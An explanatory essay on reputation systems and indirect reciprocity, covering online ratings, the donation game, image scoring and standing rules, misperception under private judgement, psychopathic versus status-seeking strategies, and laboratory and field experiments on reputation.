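# Reputation Systems: Rewarding Cooperation and Detecting Psychopathic or Status-Seeking Agents

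## What is a reputation system, and what is it supposed to find out?

A reputation system is any arrangement that records how people or machines behave and shares the record with those who may deal with them later. Examples range from village gossip to star ratings, and online marketplaces run the best-known ones. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study these systems because they let strangers cooperate when neither friendship nor a court would make them.

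A buyer finds a used laptop online. The seller lives in another country, has 400 ratings, 396 of them positive, and wants payment first. The buyer cannot inspect the laptop and will probably never trade with this person again. The record suggests that earlier buyers got what they paid for, but it doesn't show why the seller delivered. The seller may be someone who would feel bad about cheating a stranger, or someone who would cheat without guilt but has so far found it more profitable to ship. The difference may hardly matter for one laptop, but it matters a good deal if the buyer is about to send a much larger sum or the seller is about to close the account.

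Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, gives figures for the auction site eBay from a data set that Resnick and Zeckhauser had analysed. Over five months, 89% of buyer–seller pairs traded only once. Buyers left feedback on 52.1% of sales, and 99.1% of their comments were positive. Dellarocas saw two possible explanations for the high share of positive comments. Dissatisfied buyers may have kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return, or sellers may have behaved well because the ratings gave them reason to. Both explanations concern what sellers did while they were being rated, and it is harder to find out what they would have done without ratings.

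### Four parts

A reputation system needs an identity to which a record can attach, some observation of what the bearer of that identity did, a rule for judging the act, and a response from others who learn of the judgement. None of this requires a computer, as shown by an early eleventh-century letter that Jurca (2007) describes in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*. Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, wrote it to his partner Yeshua ben Ismail in Alexandria. Both belonged to the Maghribi traders, a community of Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean, so others knew them by name. The traders wrote to one another constantly about prices and about how past partners had performed. They judged partners by shared norms of business conduct and responded to bad conduct by taking their trade elsewhere. Khalluf had heard people speak badly of Yeshua but went into partnership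 with him anyway. His goods then lay unsold for years, and in the letter he asks to settle accounts.

Each part of a reputation system is easier to build online, but also easier to break. Because new accounts are easy to create, a user can drop a damaged identity and return under a new one (re-entry), or use many false identities to influence the system (a Sybil attack). Online systems also depend on users to volunteer reports of how others behaved, and nearly half of the eBay buyers in the data set left no feedback.

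The assessment rule, by which observers turn an act into a good or bad reputation, can take almost any form. In 2003 eBay published sums of positive, negative and neutral ratings from the past six months, while eLance, a marketplace for professional services, averaged scores from 1 to 5. Google ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, though the people who made the links weren't setting out to rate anything. Dellarocas concluded from some fourteen studies that eBay's buyers responded mostly to the total counts of positive and negative ratings, and after that to recent complaints. A designer can also set the response in advance with a warrant, a stake that an agent posts on a claim and forfeits if the claim proves false.

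### The donation game

Game theorists study a simpler version of the laptop sale called the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If b = 3 and c = 1, each gift gives the pair a net gain of 2. Suppose two agents take turns as donor. If both give, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. If neither gives, each ends with 0. If one accepts help and then gives none, it ends with 3 and its partner with −1.

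Suppose a donor cares only about its own payoff and nobody will ever recognise it. Let p be the probability that someone helps it later. Later donors cannot connect it with what it does today, so p is the same whether it gives or not. Giving yields 3p − 1 on average and keeping yields 3p, so keeping is always better by 1. The donor gets 3 instead of 2 if everyone else gives, and 0 instead of −1 if nobody does. Every self-interested agent can reason this way, so a population of them gives nothing, and each ends with 0 when it could have had 2.

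When both sides decide at once, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, had inmates of two Greek prisons play one. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned 3 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 9 and the cooperator earned 1. This is a donation game with b = 6 and c = 2, plus a base payment of 3 to each player, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is again three to one.

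The argument fails once agents can recognise one another, because p can then depend on whether an agent gives. If others practise indirect reciprocity, helping those known for helping others, giving now may raise the chance of receiving later. Under the right conditions, that increase makes up for what the giver loses.

### Two jobs that pull against each other

A record of conduct can make good conduct profitable whatever the agent's motives, which is its incentive function. It can also help tell agents with different motives apart, which is its screening function. This follows economists' distinction between hidden action and hidden information. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, illustrate it with a consulting firm whose client can see neither how talented the consultants are nor how hard they work. If talent alone decides the result, clients learn something about the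 consultants' fixed talent from every finished job. If all consultants are equally talented and only effort varies, clients have no trait to discover, and the firm's reputation is just their expectation that it will keep working hard because they would leave if it stopped.

Real markets mix the two, as Bar-Isaac and Tadelis say, but theorists can study incentives alone. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* assumes opportunistic sellers whose costs and abilities everyone knows, so the only remaining aim is to get them to exert high effort as often as possible.

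Good motives are easier to fake than talent. A poor cook can't produce a fine dinner just because a reviewer is at the table, but a seller without scruples can ship a laptop as promised to earn a good rating.

The donation game makes the difficulty exact. Let w be the weight that a donor puts on the recipient's payoff relative to its own, and r the value to the donor of the good name that a gift brings. The donor gives if

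3w + r > 1.

With no reputation at stake, r is 0 and only donors with w above one third give, so a gift is good evidence of concern for others. Once r exceeds 1, every donor gives, including those with w = 0. The incentive function has then succeeded completely, but a gift no longer provides any information about w. This situation, in which agents with different motives behave alike, is called pooling.

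A good sales record is weaker evidence that a seller is scrupulous when unscrupulous sellers also deliver most of the time. Suppose that half of all sellers are scrupulous and always deliver, and that the other half deliver with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a seller is scrupulous after one good sale is 1/(1 + q), which is 100% when q is 0, about 67% when q is 0.5, and about 53% when q is 0.9. If lapses occur at random, a longer record helps, and ten clean sales at q = 0.9 raise the probability to 74%. But under full pooling, where unscrupulous sellers always deliver while the ratings count, it stays at 50% even after four hundred sales.

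Dellarocas uses an example to show why even an opportunistic seller might always deliver. The seller can supply junk, which costs nothing and is worth 1 to buyers, or a good product, which costs 1 and is worth 3. Buyers who have no reason to trust the seller expect junk and bid 1. A trusted seller can charge 3 and keep 2 after costs. Cheating a trusting buyer brings in 3, one more than honesty would, but if other buyers find out, the seller earns 1 less on every later sale. With enough future sales, an opportunist does best by "masquerading", in Dellarocas's word, as a seller who never cheats.

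The same doubt applies to Khalluf's letter. He had sold Yeshua's pepper at the low price of 133 because, he wrote, he feared suspicion if he held it longer. The night before the ships sailed, new buyers arrived, and he sold his own pepper for 140 to 142. He then credited that sale to the partnership, which he was about to end. Jurca counts this generosity among the signs of a reputation mechanism at work among the traders. Khalluf could equally have acted out of fairness, and we can't tell which from the letter, because a merchant in that community had every reason to expect that others would hear how he had behaved.

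Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a general model of the problem. An agent in it chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, a, so as to maximise

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a) − γ_y·E(v_y)].

Here v_a is how much the agent cares about the cause, v_y is how much it cares about money, y is the payment per unit contributed, and C(a) is the cost. In the bracket, E(v_a) and E(v_y) are observers' estimates of the agent's public spirit and greed after they have seen the contribution and the payment. The two γ's are how much the agent cares about those estimates, and x is how visible the act is. A higher payment gives greedy people a reason to contribute, so observers learn less from a contribution. More visibility generally brings out more good deeds, but where people differ in how much they care about their image, observers begin to suspect that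 the deeds are for show.

Everyday judgement seems to match the model. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous donations typically make up less than 1% of the total and that people widely regard them as the most admirable. Even anonymous giving is not clear evidence of altruism, because people also like to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which many apparent altruists, when given the option, chose not to learn how their choices affected others and then acted selfishly.

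A reputation system can reduce the evidence about people's motives without making those motives worse. In web-based experiments that simulated an online market, *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust* found that reputation systems could reinforce people's general trust and trustworthiness, while contract enforcement did not. So a rating system might make sellers more honest in their motives while leaving buyers less able to tell which sellers are honest.

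### Psychopathic traits and psychopathic strategies

The hardest agent to detect is one that has w = 0 and judges its own interests well. Such an agent is usually called "psychopathic", a term from clinical work on people that has many implications that don't apply to the game.

Psychopathic traits are traits measured in humans, such as callousness, manipulativeness and lack of remorse. Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, trace the modern clinical picture to Hervey Cleckley, who set out 16 criteria in a 1941 book. They include superficial charm, guiltlessness, dishonesty, egocentricity, incapacity for deep love, absence of anxiety, poor judgement and failure to follow any coherent life plan. A reputation system faces roughly the problem that Cleckley's psychopath presents, which is an appealing first impression that hides inner emptiness.

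Clinicians have long followed Karpman in distinguishing primary from secondary psychopathy. People with primary psychopathy fit Cleckley's description, with hardly any conscience or guilt and no other disorder behind it. In secondary psychopathy, the antisocial conduct presumably stems from something else, such as an anxiety or mood disorder. Classic descriptions present people with the secondary form as equally prone to crime but capable of guilt, empathy and loyalty. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, which Balafoutas and colleagues gave their prisoners, measures the two separately. The first 16 of its 26 statements cover selfishness, manipulation and lack of caring, and the other 10 cover an impulsive, volatile or self-destructive style. Antisocial conduct alone is not enough to classify someone as either type, since most prisoners have behaved antisocially but only a minority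 are psychopathic.

The evidence also suggests that psychopaths are not a separate kind of person. Researchers have used taxometric methods, which test statistically whether scores reflect a natural category or a continuum, and Lilienfeld and colleagues read the results as strongly favouring one or more continua. In their own meta-analysis, total scores on the Psychopathy Checklist, the most thoroughly validated clinical measure, had modest negative correlations with the ordinary personality traits of agreeableness (−0.32) and conscientiousness (−0.14).

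Psychopathy may not be a single trait. On another widely used inventory, social and physical boldness correlates at only about 0.15 with self-centred impulsivity, so plenty of people have one without much of the other. Specialists still disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy.

According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, people with these traits are willing to admit to at least some unsavoury qualities, and self-report questionnaires do reasonably well in research settings. But respondents in those settings have little to gain or lose from their answers. Sellers would presumably answer differently if a marketplace used the same questionnaire to bar high scorers.

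A psychopathic strategy is a way of acting, by a person or a machine, that gives no weight to others' welfare and cooperates only when doing so benefits the agent. In the donation game, an agent with this strategy has w = 0 and gives if and only if r exceeds 1. A trading program built only to maximise an account balance follows such a strategy, as does a firm that obeys a safety rule only as long as the fine exceeds the saving. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about whether a program has feelings, or lacks feelings that it ought to have.

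The definition also only partly fits the clinical picture of psychopathy. Cleckley's psychopath has poor judgement and no plan, whereas a consistent psychopathic strategy takes patience and foresight, and is more like the behaviour of the self-interested agent in economics textbooks. Because the definition covers what an agent would do once cooperation stopped benefiting it, good conduct while cooperation is still beneficial cannot rule the strategy out.

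### Status-seeking

A status-seeking agent values standing or approval for its own sake. Ariely, Bracha and Meier's *Doing Good or Doing Well* studies the closest human motive, image motivation, which is the desire to be liked and well regarded by others. By definition, this motive depends on other people seeing what one does. Bénabou and Tirole's model allows for people valuing a good reputation because it is useful, for instance in attracting partners, or because esteem is pleasant. An agent following the psychopathic strategy values a good reputation only because it is useful.

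Psychopathic and status-seeking agents behave differently when approval brings no material benefit, as when a laptop seller is about to close an account for good. A seller following a psychopathic strategy takes the money and sends nothing if there is no penalty to fear. A status-seeker may still ship the laptop to get one more warm comment. With no audience, a status-seeker who cared only about approval would keep the money too. But many people who enjoy approval also care about others, and the two motives can combine in any proportion.

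The wish for approval gives people another reason to be generous when their audience admires generosity, but when the audience sees generosity as weakness, it discourages giving and can outweigh real concern for the recipient. Even when the audience admires sacrifice, Bénabou and Tirole show that competition to look holier than others can lead people to make sacrifices that add nothing to the public good.

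## How can reputation make it pay to help strangers?

In the donation game, a self-interested donor pays the cost c of giving someone the benefit b only if that brings it more help later. Two agents who keep meeting can arrange this between themselves. Suppose each helps the other in every round until one of them fails to, and after that neither helps again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the probability that another round follows. Agents who keep helping earn b − c per round, for 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. An agent that stops helping collects b once and nothing afterwards. Helping pays at least as well if

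(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping earns at least as much as cheating only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least one third. If δ is 0.5, helping earns 4 and cheating earns 3. If δ is 0.2, helping earns 2.5 and cheating still earns 3.

Most strangers, like the eBay traders in Dellarocas's data, deal with each other only once. In such a market, cheating hurts the cheater only if people other than the victim respond to it.

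### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents a model in which helping strangers can benefit the helper through reputation. Each player has an image score that starts at 0 and is visible to everyone. The computer repeatedly picks two players at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor's score goes up by one if it helps and down by one if it refuses, while the recipient's score stays the same.

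A player's strategy is a number, k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to 5, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = 6 helps nobody. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to what they earned, and the offspring inherit their parent's strategy but not its score.

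In one run, Nowak and Sigmund gave 100 players random strategies, set b = 1 and c = 0.1, and drew 125 pairs per generation, so each player took part in 2.5 interactions on average. The same two players almost never met twice. After 150 generations nearly all players had k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out. Even two interactions per lifetime can be enough for cooperation to prevail, although a defector then has only a one-in-four chance of being penalized for defecting, because it has to be the donor first and the recipient second. In these runs, though, the recipient gained ten times what the donor lost.

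### How many people need to know

Nowak and Sigmund found the general condition with a simpler version, in which a player's score is good or bad depending only on its last act as donor. Defectors never help. Discriminators help unless they know the recipient's score is bad, because they assume an unknown score is good. The chance that a donor knows the recipient's score is now q.

In a population of discriminators everyone helps, so each player earns b − c over one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone defector saves c, but it has a bad score after its first refusal. Donors who know the score then refuse it, the others help, and it earns b(1 − q) over the same two turns. Discriminators do better in the long run if

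b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 2. A defector earns 1.5 if half of all donors know its score, and 2.25 if only a quarter do. The break-even point is again one third. The algebra is the same as in the repeated game, with q in place of δ. A cheat loses out there because the same partner may come back, and here because the next partner may have heard about the cheating. Nowak and Sigmund also note the similarity to Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, under which helping relatives can spread if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

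Even if donors know enough of the other players' scores, cooperation doesn't pay if the game ends too soon. A defector starts with a good score and keeps it until its first turn as donor, so it can receive help before anyone sees it refuse to give any. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where each player has one role per round. For b = 3 and c = 1, that means more than 2 rounds if every donor knows every score (q = 1), more than 5 if q is 0.5, and more than 11 if q is 0.4. The number grows without limit as q falls towards one third.

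The conditions on δ and q combine into one if players take turns, first giving and then receiving. Let δ be the chance that the next turn comes and q the chance that a partner knows the player's record. Refusing to help saves the cost c now but loses the benefit b later with probability δq, so helping is worthwhile if δq is at least c/b. If b is three times c and the chance of another turn is 90%, at least 37% of partners must know the record.

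Large groups make this harder. Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which about ten random onlookers saw each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100. A published rating avoids this problem because a buyer can read it without having seen the earlier sale.

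Discriminators also need to be common enough, because a good score helps only when the people you meet look at scores. In Nowak and Sigmund's equations for long generations, discriminators who make up a share x of the population and know only a fraction q of scores do better than defectors if qx > c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. With q = 0.5 and a benefit three times the cost, discriminators must make up more than two thirds of the population. Changing the assessment rule does not remove the difficulty. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) stress that universal defection remains an equilibrium even under a rule that can sustain cooperation, and their learning agents often ended up there.

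When Nowak and Sigmund let offspring occasionally adopt a random strategy, cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles. Once discriminators have driven out the defectors, everyone has a good score, so unconditional helpers act and earn exactly as discriminators do and can multiply by chance. When too few discriminators remain, defectors return and exploit the unconditional helpers until discriminators recover. Cooperation lasted much longer in runs without unconditional helpers. Oddly, it was also more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, presumably because their attempts kept unconditional helpers from multiplying.

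### The price of refusing a cheat

Nowak and Sigmund note a flaw in image scoring. A discriminator who refuses to help a low-scoring player lowers its own score, because observers record the refusal without considering who was refused. The next discriminator may then refuse to help the first.

In their equations, if discriminators make up a share x of the population, the long-run share of discriminators with a good score is (1 − q)/(1 − qx). Suppose 80% of players are discriminators, 20% are defectors, and q is 0.5. Only 83% of the discriminators then have a good score, although none has ever refused anyone with a good score. Better information lowers this figure, to 36% at q = 0.9, because discriminators who learn of more bad scores refuse more often, which damages their own scores.

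A self-interested donor also has no reason to discriminate. In the notation of the previous section, a donor with w = 0 gives if r, the value of the good name that a gift brings, exceeds 1. Under image scoring, r is the same whether the recipient is generous or a cheat, so a donor should help everyone, including cheats, if r is above 1 and nobody if it is below 1. But if nobody treats cheats differently, a good name brings no extra help and r falls to 0. Nowak and Sigmund saw this happen when they simulated players who looked only at their own scores. The players helped in less than 0.1% of interactions.

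The same weakness appears when players make mistakes. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, who found that image scoring doesn't keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help when they meant to. After one player accidentally refuses to help, another refuses to help that player in return, which looks justified but earns the second player a bad score as well.

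### Judging an act by its target

The obvious response is to consider whom the donor refused. The economist Robert Sugden described such a rule, called standing, in 1986: a person loses good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares standing with three other rules. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each rule.

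| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Simple standing gives a selfish donor a reason to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Refusing saves the donor 1 in either case, but the donor loses its good name only if the recipient is good. Stern judging strengthens this reason, because a donor who helps a bad recipient loses its good name as well as the 1 it gives up. Shunning shares the flaw of image scoring, because a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad name whatever it does.

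Observers can also take the donor's own earlier reputation into account, for instance by judging a refusal to help someone in bad standing differently when the donor is in bad standing too. This gives eight situations to judge (two acts, two reputations for the donor and two for the recipient), and so 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. A player also needs a rule for when to help, which can depend on both reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of those. Combining the two kinds of rule gives 4,096 strategies. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for the ones that maintain cooperation and found eight, now known as the "leading eight".

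The assessment rules that Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, list for the eight show why there are exactly that many. All eight agree on five of the eight situations:

- Anyone who helps a good recipient becomes good, whatever the donor's earlier reputation (two situations).
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, again whatever the donor's earlier reputation (two situations).
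- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

The remaining situations are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing a bad recipient. The donor can be judged either good or bad in each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. These include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, under which a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad.

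When everyone has the same information, populations that use any of the leading eight cooperate fully, and no group of newcomers with a different strategy can do better and spread (summarised in Murase and Hilbe, 2023, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*). Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since fully described the stable rules under public assessment, where the community shares one record of reputations. Their description covers cases with errors, and they recover the leading eight from it.

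### One misperception

Most communities don't have one shared record. Hilbe and colleagues gave every player a private list of who is good and who is bad. In their main simulations, each bystander saw a given act with probability 0.9. Anyone who learned of the act, including the two people involved, had a 0.05 probability of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help.

The damage is easiest to follow in a village of four people, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, who all use stern judging and begin by thinking well of one another.

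1. Bob helps Carol. Ann misreads this as a refusal, so she alone now thinks that Bob is bad.
2. Carol helps Bob. Bob, Carol and Dan approve, because Carol has helped a good person. Ann thinks that Carol has helped a bad person, so she marks Carol down too.
3. Ann has a chance to help Carol and refuses. She believes that she has done the right thing. The other three see her refuse someone good, and all of them now think that Ann is bad.
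4. Dan has a chance to help Ann and refuses. Bob and Carol approve. Ann still thinks well of herself, so in her eyes Dan has refused a good person, and she marks him down.

Ann now thinks that everyone else is bad, and everyone else thinks that Ann is bad. Only another mistake can end the split. If Bob helps Carol, Ann sees one bad person help another, which counts as bad under stern judging. If Bob refuses to help Ann, she also counts that as bad, because she considers herself good. Ann keeps refusing to help the others, which confirms their opinion of her. All four have followed the same rule, and the only mistake was Ann's misreading in step 1.

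Hilbe and colleagues prove that under stern judging, a population of N players returns to full agreement after a single disagreement with probability 1 − 1/N, provided that nobody makes another mistake. That is 75% for the village and 98% for a group of 50. But by their formula, the group of 50 needs about 175 further interactions on average to return to agreement. With their error and observation rates, about 45 people learn of each act and two or more of them misread it, so new disagreements arise far faster than the group can resolve old ones. In their simulations, stern judges ended up assigning reputations at random.

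A population recovers from a single mistake much more easily under simple standing. Ann would still have approved of Carol in step 2, because helping is never bad under this rule. Recovery is certain, and takes a group of 50 only 49 to 57 interactions on average. But simple standing also makes a bad person good for refusing to help another bad person. Defectors can therefore earn good reputations by refusing each other, which gets easier as their number grows. In a population with equal numbers of simple-standing players, defectors and unconditional helpers, the simple-standing players considered the defectors good 31% of the time.

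Hilbe and colleagues then had each of the eight strategies compete with unconditional helpers and defectors, with helping giving a benefit five times its cost. Players mostly copied others who earned more. Four of the eight, including simple standing and stern judging, made up less than 1% of the population over time. One persisted half of the time, but only because its users thought everyone bad and never helped. Two others made up 30% and 24%.

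Only the consistent standing strategy did well, with 89%. Its users, like stern judges, think badly of a good person who helps a bad one. But they expect two people in bad standing to help each other, so defectors gain nothing by refusing one another. Even so, average cooperation rarely went above 65%. In further simulations, strategies that differed from consistent standing in a single verdict could sometimes displace it.

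Pires and Santos found something similar in a separate model with 100 players, a benefit three times the cost and error rates of 1%. Under private judgement, cooperation was close to zero for simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Image scoring produced the most cooperation, though still below 65%. Its observers ignore the recipient's reputation. That weakness helps here, because a disagreement about Bob cannot turn into a disagreement about Carol.

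### Getting people to agree again

Pires and Santos call the underlying problem the "punishment dilemma". When people disagree about who is bad, some observers see a justified refusal to help as unjustified and punish the person who refused. The proposed solutions either restore agreement or make disagreements less harmful.

Gossip can bring people's opinions of each other into agreement. The players in Hilbe and colleagues' model never talk to each other. If Ann had told Dan that Bob refused Carol, Dan could have corrected her before she acted on it. Hilbe and colleagues cite experimental evidence that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their behaviour even when they all saw the same event. They suggest that rules which fail under private judgement may sustain full cooperation once people share and discuss what they know, though they did not simulate this. Gossip can also lead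 people to agree on a false story, which could give Bob a bad reputation he doesn't deserve.

A public institution, such as a guild, a court or a ratings site, can go further by issuing one verdict for everybody. This restores the setting in which the leading eight work. Suppose a village clerk, rather than Ann, misreads Bob's act and records a refusal. Everyone now thinks Bob is bad, so anyone who refuses him keeps a good name, and no quarrel follows. Bob may miss out on help for a while, but he becomes good again as soon as he helps someone in good standing.

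Observers can also judge with empathy, which in these models means judging a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. In step 3, Ann refused Carol because she thought Carol was bad. If the others had judged Ann by that belief, she would have kept her good reputation and the split would have stopped there. But they would need to know what Ann believed, and a defector could claim to have thought badly of everyone it refused.

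Tolerance requires less of observers. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines two kinds of generosity: sometimes helping a person in bad standing, and sometimes judging an apparently bad act to be good. Cooperation can survive only a limited amount of forgiveness. If observers forgive a refusal with probability t, a lone defector among discriminators meets a refusal with probability q(1 − t), so cooperation requires q(1 − t) > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, observers can forgive up to 63% of refusals before defection becomes the better strategy. If q is only 0.4, the limit is 17%.

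A finer scale can also reduce the effect of mistakes. If Ann rates Bob from 0 to 10 and helps anyone with 5 or more, she still helps him after one misread act lowers his score from 8 to 7. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue for scores of this kind in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Online ratings work roughly like this, since one unfair complaint hardly lowers the score of a seller with 396 positive ratings.

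To fix this, Pires and Santos propose adding an artificial agent that takes part in the game itself. It always helps people it considers good and refuses the rest. It may run as many copies, but they all share one set of opinions. Each time a person is paired with a partner, there is a fixed probability that the partner is this agent instead of another person. Pires and Santos assume that people judge the agent only by whether it helps, whatever they think of the recipient, because earlier research found that people judge machines by their actions and other people by their intentions.

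Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation rose even when only a small share of interactions were with the agent. Stern judging and shunning required a larger share, but then almost everyone suddenly began to cooperate. Because the agent deals directly with a large part of the population, it can tell defectors from the rest better than people can. It refuses defectors more accurately, helpers earn more, and the reputations people give to helpers and defectors diverge. An agent that helped everybody reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that helped nobody reduced it in most cases.

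Greater agreement did not always explain the rise in cooperation. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where people had previously agreed that nearly everyone was bad. The results also depended on how people judged the agent. When they judged it by the same rule they applied to everyone else, cooperation improved under simple standing and stern judging, but the agent no longer reduced disagreement under stern judging.

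Pires and Santos got these results from a model, not from experiments with people. Because all copies of the agent share the same opinions, when one misremembers someone's reputation, they all do. And with the agent doing the discriminating, most of the simulated people switched to helping everyone. Defectors took over populations like that in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles, so cooperation might not last long if the operator turned the agent off.

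### Players who cannot lie

Nowak and Sigmund wrote that indirect reciprocity was likely to involve "anticipation, planning, deception, and manipulation" and that they would need drastically simplified models to understand its basic mechanisms. Later modellers have added errors and private opinions, but the players in the models described here still have strategies and no motives. In a population without defectors, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically, which is an example of pooling. The models therefore explain how reputation creates incentives to help, but they explain little about screening.

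The defectors also never build up a good reputation to exploit later. They openly refuse everyone from their first turn. They can't choose to refuse only when unobserved, because onlookers in Hilbe and colleagues' model see each act with a fixed probability, and the donor can neither predict nor change whether they see it. A donor who could tell when nobody was looking would refuse only then and keep a spotless record. Players also keep one identity for life. Since newcomers start with a good score in Nowak and Sigmund's model, a defector who could re-enter under a new name could refuse to help, then return and receive help as a newcomer.

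Errors in these models affect defectors and helpers at random, but a liar can choose whom to lie about and when. Just before Bob needs help, a rival could falsely report that he refused Carol. A defector could hide its refusals or claim that its victims were already bad. That excuse works best among observers who judge with empathy.

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it. That leaves them with only their own experience, so q falls. If reports from others had raised q from 0.2 to 0.6, enough lying would bring it back to 0.2, and with b = 3 and c = 1, helping a stranger would no longer be worthwhile.

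## Do people behave better when their reputation is at stake?

In the models of indirect reciprocity, people reward others for a good record, and the prospect of this reward makes people more helpful. Experimenters have tested both assumptions, mostly with students playing for small sums, and found fairly good support for both. Very few experiments test whether people learn anything about someone's motives from that person's record.

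### Rewards for a good record

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) had 80 Swiss students play a donation game in eight groups of ten. Each student played under a pseudonym, six times as donor and six times as recipient. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. Donors could see every choice the recipient had made as a donor, and knew the recipient could never repay them. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a better average record of giving than those who got nothing. Students who seldom gave saved their gifts for players with very good records.

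So a good reputation earned players money. But no group played without records, so the experiment can't show how much the records increased giving. Because every gift also improved the donor's own record, a student who gave to a generous player may have been rewarding that player or trying to improve their own record.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a later experiment that tested which assessment rule people use. Milinski and his colleagues formed 23 groups of six students and added to each a seventh player secretly instructed to refuse everyone. The others penalised donors who refused this player almost as often as image scoring predicts, although under simple standing these donors should have kept a good name. The donors seem to have expected the penalty, because they compensated by refusing other people less often.

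This is a problem for the theory, because under all of the leading eight rules, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To judge whether a refusal was fair, an observer has to know whom the donor refused, whether that person's own refusals were fair, and so on back through the history. A running total still works when some of the history is missing. However, *Helping in humans and other animals* calls the evidence mixed and cites more recent experiments in which people did consider the context of an act.

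People also reward good records outside the laboratory. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, used a website whose members ask each other for free services. They invented profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, then sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to grant a request from a profile with a history of helping. Because the profiles were invented, real differences in character could not explain the result.

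In most laboratory games, the computer assigns partners. On a site like this one, members can also use a person's record to decide whether to deal with them. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* calls this partner selection and distinguishes it from indirect reciprocity. Granting a stranger's request involves some of both.

Students and website users are a narrow sample of humanity. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) ran economic games with 496 people in four rural Colombian communities and report both direct and indirect reciprocity (*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*).

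### Taking the record away

To measure the effect of incentives, experimenters have to change only whether a record counts. They often use a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. In a typical version, four people can each put €1 into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone pays in, each gains €1. If one person holds back, that person gains €1.50 and the others gain €0.50 each. Contributions usually start high and then fall quickly.

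Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck found in 2002 that reputation could keep contributions to a public good from falling. Their groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a donation game, and players kept the same pseudonyms in both. Contributions stayed at their high starting level, and players who had not contributed received fewer gifts in the next donation round. After round 16, the experimenters told some groups that only public goods rounds would follow. They report that contributions in these groups then collapsed.

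The collapse could partly reflect the approaching end of the game. In a 2004 experiment, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski controlled for this by giving every player two names. Players used one name in both games and the other only in public goods rounds, so what they did under the second name couldn't affect their chances of receiving gifts. Ten groups of six played ten public goods rounds under the name used in both games and then five under the other, and ten more groups did the reverse. In both orders, people contributed much more under the name used in both games. This is good evidence for the incentive function, because the same people behaved differently when their choices could affect how others treated them in another game.

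Players even rewarded generosity that did not benefit their group. In another experiment from 2002, students in groups of six could pay 2.50 marks to give another player 4, and could do the same for UNICEF. Those who gave to UNICEF received more from the other players in the next round. Perhaps the others took the donation as a sign of kindness, but it was not a very reliable one, because students in control groups, who knew that nobody would hear about their donations, gave UNICEF much less.

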